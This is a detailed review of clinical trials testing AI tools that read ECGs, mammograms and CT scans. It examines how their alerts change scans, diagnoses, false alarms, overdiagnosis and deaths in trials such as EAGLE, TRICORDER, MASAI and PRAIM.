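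A larger British trial, SAFER, may settle how much screening helps. It is the largest randomized trial of atrial fibrillation screening so far, according to NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Cambridge-led study becomes largest randomised atrial fibrillation screening trial ever undertaken* (2025). Its researchers are using health records to count serious health problems in the screened and unscreened groups, and expect results in 2028.

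## AI-read ECGs in trials and hospitals

Several trials of AI-ECGs have scored every patient but shown the results to only some of the doctors, to measure how much care an alert causes. Such trials are still uncommon. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* found only 11 prospective clinical trials of AI-ECGs of any kind.

### Scans and diagnoses after an alert

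*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) gives the main results of EAGLE, a trial of 22,641 US adults with no known heart failure who had an ECG in ordinary care. The researchers randomly divided 120 primary care teams into two groups. The software scored every ECG and flagged 6% of the patients in each group, but only one group of teams saw the results, in a report in the patient's record. If the report was positive, those teams also got emails suggesting an echocardiogram.

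*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese teaching hospital, none of them under a cardiologist's care. The software flagged about 9% of them. For half the patients, a positive result immediately put a warning on the doctor's screen, and the doctor decided how to respond.

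The table compares flagged patients in the two trials. A new diagnosis here means an ejection fraction of 50% or less, found within 90 days in EAGLE and within 30 days in the Taiwan trial.

| Per 1,000 flagged patients | EAGLE, alert hidden | EAGLE, alert shown | Taiwan, alert hidden | Taiwan, alert shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram | 381 | 496 | 425 | 367 |
| Had a new diagnosis | 145 | 195 | 86 | 126 |

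In EAGLE, showing the alert led to about 115 extra scans and 50 extra diagnoses per 1,000 flagged patients. About three-quarters of the scans in the alert group would have happened without it.

The extra scans led to a diagnosis in 43% of cases, compared with 38% for the scans that doctors ordered without an alert. Doctors presumably scan the most worrying patients first, yet they had apparently been passing over flagged patients who were about as likely to be ill as the ones they scanned.

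The gain is smaller with a stricter definition of the disease. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, 22.7% of scans showed an ejection fraction of 40% or less when doctors saw the alert, compared with 22.1% when they did not. That works out to about 28 extra diagnoses per 1,000 flagged patients, or one for every four extra scans. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages, which would give 23 extra diagnoses, but its case counts fit the order given here.) With only 78 cases against 56, chance could account for the difference. At the paper's assumed price of $1,801 per scan, each extra diagnosis cost about $7,000 in echocardiograms, before any follow-up.

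The alerts in EAGLE added echocardiograms rather than redirecting them from other patients. There were 115 extra scans per 1,000 flagged patients, and doctors did not scan fewer of the patients whom the software had not flagged, about 17% of whom had a scan in each group. EAGLE is often cited as evidence that AI finds more disease without more scanning, because 19.2% of all patients in the alert group had an echocardiogram, compared with 18.2% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. But the software flagged so few people that the extra scans come to only about 7 per 1,000 patients overall, which is hard to detect when 182 per 1,000 have a scan anyway.

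The whole-trial figures may also overstate the software's benefit. The alert group had about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients than the other group, but only about three of the five were in flagged patients, so an alert can't have led to the other two. Doctors could look up negative results in the record, which might have made some more attentive, but chance or differences between the care teams seem more likely explanations.

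### Fewer scans and more diagnoses in Taiwan

The Taiwanese result looks better, because flagged patients had more diagnoses but no more scans. Among flagged patients, 34.2% of scans showed a low ejection fraction when doctors saw the alert, compared with 20.2% when they did not.

The alert also led to more cardiology consultations. In the alert group, 29.3% of flagged patients saw a cardiologist, compared with 23.5% in the other group, or about 58 more per 1,000. Tsai and colleagues describe the AI as improving diagnosis without increasing the use of healthcare, but a consultation takes a specialist's time and can lead to further tests and treatment. They noticed the increase only after the trial and advise treating it as a hypothesis.

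The consultations explain part of the improvement. Of the 40 extra diagnoses per 1,000 flagged patients, about 28 were in people who saw a cardiologist. But the share of scans that found a low ejection fraction also rose among flagged patients who did not see one, from 18% to 32%. This is puzzling, because every flagged patient had the same warning, so doctors couldn't have used it to choose which of them to scan. Perhaps the warning led doctors to examine these patients more carefully and then choose better, as Tsai and colleagues suggest. Chance may also have contributed, since the comparison rests on 79 diagnoses against 50.

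Changes to the trial's plan are another reason for caution. The researchers originally registered a study of 84,000 patients at several centres, with an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days as the main outcome. They ran it at one hospital, with a cutoff of 50% and a period of 30 days, and did not update the registry until October 2024, more than a year after the last patients joined. The cutoff matters because the clearest gain was in ejection fractions between 31% and 40%. Among flagged patients, doctors found 15 cases of 30% or less with the alert and 17 without it, so the AI did not help them find the most serious cases.

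*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), published in October, combined the two trials with a smaller one of 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Patients whose doctors had the AI's results were 36% more likely to get a new diagnosis (plausible range 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The number of echocardiograms was almost the same, at 2% higher (plausible range 4% lower to 9% higher). That estimate excludes the Nigerian trial, which gave every woman in its AI group a scan.

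The lack of a significant difference in scans does not rule out a real increase. If 18% of patients would have a scan anyway, a 9% rise means 16 more scans per 1,000 patients, compared with about five extra diagnoses. The Nigerian trial also fits poorly in the estimate for diagnoses, because scanning everyone in one group is bound to find more disease there. The paper rates the certainty of its main finding as "high" in the text but "low" in its summary table. The lower rating seems fairer, because the doctors all knew which patients had an AI result and the three groups of patients had little in common.

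Ahmed and colleagues also report that about 20% of positive results proved correct in EAGLE, compared with 34% in Taiwan. The American alerts look much less reliable in this comparison because the EAGLE figure divides the diagnoses by all flagged patients, including the half who never had a scan. Among those who had one, about 39% of positive results proved correct.

### Whether patients fared better

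In EAGLE, about 95% of patients newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction had a prescription for at least one of the standard drugs, according to the cost-effectiveness paper. Some may already have been taking one, since the same drugs also treat high blood pressure.

EAGLE did not test whether those patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital, so the paper estimates these outcomes with a model. Based on earlier research, the model assumes that 9.8% of people with an untreated low ejection fraction develop heart failure each year, compared with 6.5% of those treated. On that basis, AI screening adds $386 to the average patient's lifetime costs and the equivalent of about five days of healthy life. The cost per healthy year gained is $27,858, well below the paper's $100,000 threshold for good value.

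The model assumes the benefit of early treatment rather than demonstrating it in the patients the AI found. It also assumes that the echocardiograms produced no incidental findings that needed follow-up, which leaves out much of the care cascade. The average gain is only five days, so modest harm or cost from incidental findings could change the result.

The Taiwanese inpatient trial did count deaths and found no difference between the groups. Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.5% in the other group. A month is too short to judge the effect of drugs that people take for years. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither trial was designed to show a benefit to patients, and that about half the flagged patients in each had no further work-up.

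New trials may not soon show whether using AI to read ECGs improves patients' health. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes HEART-AI, a randomized trial of software that looks for several kinds of structural heart disease. Its main outcomes include the number of diagnoses and the time to an echocardiogram, which again measure what doctors do rather than how patients fare.

### An alert that predicted death

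One trial, with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients in Taiwan, did find fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI-ECG that estimates a patient's risk of dying rather than naming a disease. If a patient in the alert group scored above the 95th percentile of a reference population, the doctor got a text message within minutes. About 10% of emergency patients and inpatients score that high, because they are sicker than the reference population.

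Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The relative reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Nearly all the benefit was in flagged patients, whose risk of death was 31% lower if their doctor received the alert. Topol, in *when medical ai is lifesaving*, reports 7 fewer deaths per 100 flagged patients and compares this favourably with the best medical treatments.

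It is not clear how a text message could save lives. Chin Lin, who led the trial, told Merschel (2023), in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, that the team did not know the right response to an alert, so it asked doctors to take the alert seriously and use their own judgement. Flagged patients in the alert group then received more intensive care, but this covers many different decisions, and the trial cannot show which of them saved lives.

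Among flagged patients, 0.2% died of heart problems when the doctor got the alert and 2.4% when the doctor did not. That difference accounts for only about 2 of the 7 deaths avoided per 100 flagged patients, so most of the benefit must have come from fewer deaths from other causes. In the group without alerts, a high score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis. The software seems to flag people who are very ill in general, and doctors may have helped them in ways that had little to do with the heart.

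Rohan Khera, a cardiologist at Yale who was not involved in the trial, suggested to Merschel that the extra attention and testing might matter more than the AI's predictions, since closely watched patients tend to do better. If so, a simpler warning score might work just as well. A trial could test this by sending the same number of alerts for two groups, using AI to select patients in one and a simpler score in the other.

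The trial may also overstate the number of lives a hospital could save by switching the alerts on for everyone. The same doctors looked after patients with and without alerts, so if intensive care beds were scarce, flagged patients in the alert group may have got beds that would otherwise have gone to the comparison group. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

The size of the effect is a reason to want a second trial. Lin called the results "shocking", and it would be remarkable if text messages prevented one death for every 14 flagged patients. Several of the researchers could also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Still, the trial was randomized and its main outcome was death, so it is stronger evidence of benefit than any study that counts only diagnoses. The doctors in it had a score but no diagnosis or instructions, and patients apparently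 did better.

### A stethoscope that few doctors kept using

TRICORDER, a British trial, tested the effect of giving general practices an AI stethoscope. Under the trial's protocol, clinicians used it at their own discretion, with a regional guideline to help them. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple ECG, and three algorithms then give yes/no answers for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation and heart valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and 109 to carry on as usual.

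After a year, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others. Their rate was 6% lower, with a plausible range from 14% lower to 2% higher. The device was also meant to help doctors catch heart failure before it put people in hospital, but it made no difference there. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* also reports no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

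Low use is the obvious explanation. Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with about 702,000 registered patients, so they used the device on fewer than 2% of those patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, the researchers said the device added steps to consultations and did not connect well with the practices' record systems.

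Many people first heard of TRICORDER as a success in August 2025, when the BBC and the *Guardian* reported that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. That figure comes from a second analysis, which compared examined patients with similar patients at the other practices. The examined patients had 2.33 times as many diagnoses of heart failure, 3.45 times as many of atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as many of valve disease.

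The statistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) why this is weaker evidence. The trial randomized practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine, and a doctor is more likely to use a heart device when a patient seems to have heart trouble. The comparison therefore depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups. It also covers only about half the people examined, because the researchers couldn't link the others to their records.

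The randomized result gives some reason to doubt that the device doubles diagnoses. If the patients examined had only an average risk of heart failure, a 2.33-fold increase in diagnoses among these patients, who made up fewer than 2% of the total, would raise the practices' diagnoses by about 2%, which is already at the top of the plausible range. But these patients were older than average and many had symptoms, so they should have accounted for more than 2% of diagnoses, and a 2.33-fold increase should have raised the total further. A smaller benefit would fit both results.

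Digital Health reports that when doctors did use the stethoscope, two-thirds of the people it flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. The researchers advise using it only for patients with symptoms. Heart failure is more common in that group, so a larger share of the alerts would be correct. In TRICORDER, the stethoscope did not change care on a large scale, but it still led to unneeded tests for some patients.

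### From a heart test to a liver test

Software can also use ECGs to look for diseases outside the heart. Liver scarring affects the heart in ways that show up on an ECG, so Mayo Clinic researchers trained a model to look for advanced liver disease, which often has no symptoms until it is irreversible. *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* (Boateng and Duong, 2026) summarises DULCE, the trial that tested the model on 15,596 adults who had an ECG for ordinary reasons. For half of the 98 primary care teams, a patient score above 0.51 triggered a notification recommending liver scarring tests that don't require a biopsy.

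Any liver disease found this way is an incidental finding, and one that no human reader would have seen in the tracing.

The software flagged about 17% of patients, nearly three times the share in EAGLE. Within 180 days, doctors diagnosed advanced liver disease in 1.0% of all patients in the notification group and 0.5% of the others. The next table shows the results for flagged patients. The "milder scarring" row is all diagnoses of scarring minus the advanced ones.

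| New diagnoses per 1,000 flagged patients | Notification hidden | Notification shown |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced liver disease | 11 | 44 |
| Milder scarring | 0 | 40 |

More than half of the 73 extra diagnoses were of milder scarring, which doctors almost never found without the notification. Some of these patients may avoid serious disease because they now know to lose weight or stop drinking. Others may have been overdiagnosed. The trial cannot separate the two groups, because it measured diagnoses, not liver failure, cancer or death. David Rushlow, a family doctor who worked on the study, said in a Mayo Clinic announcement that the technology "in some cases, may have saved lives". The researchers plan to follow the newly diagnosed patients for two years, which should help show how many need treatment. Without a comparison group, though, the follow-up won't show how these patients would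 have done undiagnosed.

The threshold of 0.51 looks like a probability but isn't one. A doctor could easily take it to mean that a flagged patient is more likely than not to have advanced liver disease, yet only 4.4% of flagged patients were diagnosed with it. Some doctors ignored the notification, so the true share with the disease was probably higher, but it cannot have been close to half. Boateng and Duong put the share of adults with advanced liver disease at 2% to 5%. Even if 5% of these patients had it and the software flagged every one of them, only about 29% of flagged patients would have had the disease.

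### Suspected heart attacks

In the most urgent type of heart attack, called STEMI, a blocked artery usually causes a recognisable change in the ECG. The hospital then activates its catheterization laboratory, where a team threads a tube into the heart's arteries and opens the blockage with a small balloon. Delaying treatment lets more heart muscle die, but a false activation puts a patient through an invasive test and may call in a team at night unnecessarily. AI could therefore help by catching heart attacks that doctors miss and by preventing false activations.

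*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,524 emergency patients with heart symptoms in Busan, South Korea. On alternate days, doctors saw the AI's reading on screen as soon as they had recorded the ECG; on the other days, they worked without it. They did not have to act on the reading.

On AI days, 57.6% of patients had a procedure to open an artery, compared with 51.2% on other days. The average time from arrival to the procedure was 40 minutes on AI days and 47 on other days. The difference was largest for patients without typical symptoms such as chest pain, whose heart attacks are easiest to miss. Their average was 42 minutes on AI days and 57 on other days. About 17% of patients died in hospital, both on AI days and on other days.

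The AI may not have caused the extra procedures, because the patients differed. On AI days 48% were women, compared with 63% on other days, and more patients were in the most urgent category. Both differences would make heart attacks more likely on AI days. Alternating days should produce similar groups, and a 15-point gap in the share of women would almost never arise by chance among so many patients. Something else must have influenced who entered the study on which days, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers measured.

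Choi and colleagues checked the AI's accuracy on just 118 ECGs, 60 of which showed a STEMI according to a panel of experts. The AI recognised 58 of the 60, while the doctors alone recognised 41. On the other 58 ECGs, the AI gave 14 false alarms and the doctors gave 9. About half the ECGs showed a heart attack, a far higher share than in most emergency departments. If 50 of every 1,000 patients had a STEMI, the same error rates would mean that the AI found about 14 more heart attacks than the doctors and gave about 82 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile if a doctor can dismiss a false alarm by repeating the ECG, but not if each one activates the laboratory. Choi and colleagues say they could not measure how many consultations and further tests the alerts caused.

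Other studies suggest that AI would reduce false activations, but they applied it to ECGs after the patients' treatment was over. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* looked back at activations at one US hospital. A second study, described in the American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations*, did the same at three. The table shows what would have happened if the hospitals had activated the laboratory only when the AI result supported it. Some figures are approximate because they come from published percentages.

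| | One hospital | Three hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Activations studied | 304 | 1,032 |
| False activations | 118 | 431 |
| False activations the AI would have prevented | 86 | about 350 |
| Real heart attacks the AI would have missed | about 20 | about 48 |

Both studies report that the AI was more sensitive than the standard method of reading ECGs, which is true when only the tracings are compared. But every patient had gone to the laboratory because someone thought it necessary. Also requiring a positive AI result would have delayed or denied treatment to about 20 people at the first hospital and 48 at the other three, while preventing four to seven false activations for each missed heart attack. Most doctors would probably consider that a bad trade-off if a negative AI result were final, though in practice they could repeat the ECG or wait for a blood test.

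These studies also include only patients for whom someone activated the laboratory. The AI would have flagged some other patients too, correctly or not, and the false alarms among them could offset part of the reduction in unnecessary procedures. This may explain why AI appears to reduce such procedures in the American studies but gave more false alarms than doctors in the Busan study. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes the gains in the three-hospital study as "modeled rather than observed". No doctor saw the score, so the studies can't show whether one would have trusted it enough to cancel an activation.

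*An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes an alarm that combined the AI's reading with chest pain symptoms and a blood test for heart damage. About 93% of its STEMI alarms were correct. The median time from ECG to activation fell from six minutes among 57 patients before the hospital introduced the alarm to four minutes among 32 patients afterward. The symptoms and blood test add information that the ECG lacks, which is probably one reason so few of the alarms were false.

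ARISE, a randomized trial in Taiwan, provides stronger evidence. It covered 43,234 patients, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. The median time from arrival to treatment in the emergency department was 82 minutes when doctors received AI alerts and 96 minutes without them. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that 89.5% of positive results were correct and that fewer patients in the alert group died of heart problems. But the comparison of treatment times included only 77 patients in one group and 68 in the other, all at one hospital, and the analysis did not keep all patients in their randomly assigned groups.

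ARISE shows that a hospital can use a heart attack alert without being overwhelmed by false alarms, and that the alert probably speeds up treatment. Its main outcomes were treatment times, new diagnoses of a low ejection fraction and deaths, so it did not test whether AI prevents false activations. Calling off an activation because of a negative score is riskier than starting one sooner because of a positive score, since a mistake could leave a heart attack untreated. Timothy Henry, who presented the three-hospital results, said that studies of the software in actual use are still needed.

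## AI-read scans and X-rays in trials and hospitals

Breast screening gives a fuller picture of follow-up than the ECG trials because screening programmes already record most of the steps, including recalls and biopsies, as well as the cancers. If a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more imaging, and some recalled women then have a biopsy.

Wang and colleagues report that US clinics recall 10–12% of women at each screening, while organised European programmes recall about 3–7%. After ten years of annual screening, 7–12% of women have had a biopsy that found no cancer. False alarms can also discourage women from returning for screening. In an analysis of more than 3.5 million mammograms, 77% of women returned after a normal result, compared with 61% after a false alarm that led to early repeat scans.

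### Older software that added recalls

In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, which marked suspicious spots on the image for the radiologist to check. Fenton and colleagues studied its effects in 2007, using records from 43 US facilities, seven of which had started to use it. At those seven, the number of women recalled rose from 101 to 132 per 1,000 mammograms, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

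The mix of cancers detected did seem to change. In situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding breast tissue, and some never will. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that detection of these cancers rose by 34%, with no matching rise in invasive cancers. Chance could explain that increase.

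Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at the seven facilities after the change, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, included 1,013 such women and also found no gain in sensitivity. Recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a much smaller increase than in the first study. When that summary appeared, US clinics were using the software on almost three-quarters of screening mammograms.

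### One reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, a randomized trial with 105,934 women, AI software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

When a mammogram scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the image themselves. It labelled roughly the top 1% of mammograms "extra high risk", and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

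Lång and colleagues call the score calibrated, by which they mean that its makers set it so that each of the ten scores would cover about a tenth of mammograms. The score ranks mammograms and does not correspond to any particular probability of cancer. The tenths were only approximate, since about 7% of the women in the trial scored 10. The table shows what happened to the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

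| Score | Mammograms | Recalls | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 440 | 36 | 1 |
| 10, but not in the top 1% | 2,385 | 227 | 72 | 30 |
| Top 1% | 490 | 189 | 136 | 278 |

In MASAI, the software ranked the scans very well, placing more than half of the cancers in the top 1%. Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the top 1%, despite their instructions. Recalling all 490 would have increased the AI group's recalls by about a third. The trial's low false positive rate therefore depended on radiologists being willing to overrule the software, which less experienced readers might do less often.

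About half of the recalled women had scored 1 to 9, and only 8% of them had cancer. The radiologists recalled about a quarter of them because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump, rather than the image.

MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's score while they read each mammogram. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, reasoning that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring mammograms if they knew cancer was rare among them, and would look harder at high-scoring ones. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an AI's probabilities because they combined them poorly with their own readings. MASAI's radiologists did better, perhaps because the score also determined how much attention each mammogram got.

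### A second look in Germany

In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two features of the viewer, each with its own threshold on the same kind of 0-to-1 score.

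In the AI group, 59% of mammograms had very low scores and carried a "normal" tag in the worklist. About 1.5% had scores high enough for a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert. The other mammograms came with no AI result.

This order keeps the radiologist's first opinion independent of the AI, which reduces the risk of automation bias. The safety net worked as follows in the AI group of 260,739 women:

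| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged the mammogram normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Woman had cancer | 204 |

About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, roughly twice the share among all recalled women. Eisemann and colleagues say these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That claim is probably too strong, since the second radiologist might have spotted some of them.

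### More cancers for about the same number of recalls

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the full MASAI results. The next table compares them with PRAIM's results, which are statistical estimates adjusted for differences between the groups.

| | MASAI, no AI | MASAI, AI | PRAIM, no AI | PRAIM, AI |
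|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 19.4 | 20.9 | 38.3 | 37.4 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 25.5% | 30.5% | 14.9% | 17.9% |
| Cancers that were in situ | 17% | 20% | about 14% | about 21% |

In the randomized MASAI trial, the AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers than the other group, so it had only seven more false positives. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. These results are far better than the older software's.

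The German result is less secure. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer, and some used the AI viewer for the tagged mammograms and another viewer for the rest, so the two groups of women differed from the start. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the comparison group had 38.4. After the researchers adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read the mammogram, the AI group had slightly fewer. The adjustment held up when they tested it in several ways, but the claim that AI did not add recalls in PRAIM depends on it. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

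In PRAIM, there were 10.4 biopsies per 1,000 women in the AI group and 9.6 in the group without AI, although chance could explain the difference. Almost 65% of the biopsies in the AI group found cancer, compared with 59% in the other group, so the extra biopsies were not mostly wasted.

MASAI's recall rate of about 2% was low even for Europe, and most of its radiologists were experienced. A US clinic that recalls 10% of women could get quite different results from the same software.

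### Earlier treatment or more overdiagnosis

The extra cancers may be ones that doctors can now treat earlier, or they may be overdiagnosed. The positive predictive value goes up in both cases.

An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, sees the extra cancers in MASAI as a sign of "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis", because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a harmless cancer would usually be small and confined to the breast too, so these features are also consistent with overdiagnosis.

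A cancer's grade describes how abnormal its cells look and helps predict how the cancer will behave. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that AI found no extra low-grade cancers of the main in situ type. Of the 21 extra cancers of this type, 12 were high-grade and nine were intermediate. Among invasive cancers, however, 33 of the 53 extra cases were of the lowest grade.

PRAIM gives more cause for concern. AI support led radiologists to detect about one more cancer per 1,000 women, and more than half of that increase was in situ. Detection of the lowest-grade invasive cancers also rose, while detection of the highest-grade ones fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. There is no obvious reason the software would make two radiologists miss aggressive cancers, so the groups probably still differed after adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues say the additional in situ cancers raise the question of overdiagnosis.

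The final MASAI results help separate the two readings. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are found after a normal mammogram and before the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard reading by two radiologists. This was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard reading, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

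Adding the interval cancers to those found at screening gives a rough test of whether AI only brought diagnoses forward. If it did, and all of these cancers would have surfaced within two years, the two groups should have the same total. The table combines the figures from the two papers. "Aggressive" here means any molecular type other than luminal A, and these types tend to have a worse outlook. The "other invasive" row includes a few unclassifiable tumours.

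| Type of cancer | AI: at screening | AI: interval | AI: total | No AI: at screening | No AI: interval | No AI: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive invasive | 98 | 43 | 141 | 77 | 59 | 136 |
| Other invasive | 172 | 32 | 204 | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| In situ | 68 | 7 | 75 | 45 | 4 | 49 |
| All | 338 | 82 | 420 | 262 | 93 | 355 |

AI-supported screening found 21 more aggressive cancers, and 16 fewer turned up later as interval cancers, as expected from earlier detection. Screening also found 55 more cancers of the other two types, but interval cancers of those types did not fall.

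That leaves 65 more cancers in the AI group, nearly all in situ or the less aggressive invasive type. Some may be overdiagnosed. But slow-growing cancers often take more than two years to cause symptoms, so many of the 65 might have shown up at the next screening or the one after. That makes 65 closer to an upper limit on overdiagnosis than an estimate of it. The numbers in each row are also small enough that chance could have affected the pattern.

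Overdiagnosis may also explain part of the reported gain in sensitivity. Sensitivity, the share of cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. An overdiagnosed cancer counts as one that screening caught. If all 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, sensitivity without them would be 77%, and about half the gain would disappear.

### Outcomes that would settle the question

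If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the gap of 65 should shrink in the next rounds of screening, and any gap that remains would point to overdiagnosis. Lång and colleagues mention that any more sensitive test finds unusually many cancers when a programme first uses it, and that the number then levels off.

This comparison works only if the women who had standard screening don't switch to AI. If they do, AI will find the same kinds of extra cancers in them, and the gap will close even if those cancers are harmless. That could easily happen, because many Swedish regions have already started using AI for screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

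The number of large or advanced cancers is a better measure of benefit than the number of cancers found, because overdiagnosis does not reduce it. During screening and the following two years, 82 women in MASAI's AI group and 96 in the other group were found to have an invasive cancer larger than two centimetres. The difference favours AI but could be due to chance. Deaths from breast cancer would be the most convincing outcome, but they take many years to accumulate and are so rare that even a trial of 100,000 women might not show a difference.

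Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to see how many of the women involved develop cancer within two to three years. Few cancers would suggest that the radiologists were right to reject the alerts, while many would mean that they had missed chances to treat cancer earlier. But radiologists presumably rejected the least convincing alerts, so these results can't show what would have happened to the women whose alerts led to a diagnosis if those alerts had been rejected too.

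The main outcome of ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial, is advanced cancer. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the researchers approached women whose mammogram was normal but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. They randomly assigned the women who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan or no scan. After 27 months, they will count interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes, so finding a tiny, harmless tumour by MRI will not count as a success.

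An alert that leads to an MRI can start a long cascade of tests and treatment, so the benefit needs to be large. Wang and colleagues cite a study of insured US women in which every 1,000 breast MRIs led to about 50 more imaging tests, 173 more procedures and 130 more outpatient visits than the same number of mammograms.

### Recalls that AI could prevent

AI can also reduce follow-up if clinics trust its normal results. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal. Of these women, 82 had a biopsy and 20 had cancer. That is about 94 false alarms for each cancer found, compared with fewer than five among all recalled women.

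Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged mammograms. Recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard screening, and detection would still have been about 17% higher. But the clinics would have missed those 20 cancers, and a woman whose cancer was missed because no human looked at her mammogram might not accept the average benefit as a justification. The estimate also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms just as they did in the study, though they might read them differently with all the easy ones removed.

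Studies of actual use have had mixed results. In ScreenTrustCAD, which Eisemann and colleagues mention, AI replaced one of the two readers, and recalls fell by 4% while detection rose by 4%. The European panel cites a non-randomized study in which false positives fell by 32% and detection rose by 17%. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe, two radiologists read every mammogram with AI support, and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The effect on follow-up seems to depend on how the clinic uses the score as well as on its accuracy.

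Updating the software may change the results again. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%, so the update mostly improved the scores of cancers radiologists were already catching.

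### Lung clots that nobody was looking for

Unlike breast-screening software, some software searches scans for problems unrelated to the reason for the scan. For example, people with cancer often have CT scans to check on their tumours, and 1–5% of those scans also show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs.

Radiologists often miss incidental lung clots in patients with cancer. Wiklund, Medson and Elf (2022), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer*, reviewed 1,892 scans and found clots on 75. The original reports had mentioned only 16 of the 75, according to a summary from the European Society of Radiology, while an AI program detected 68.

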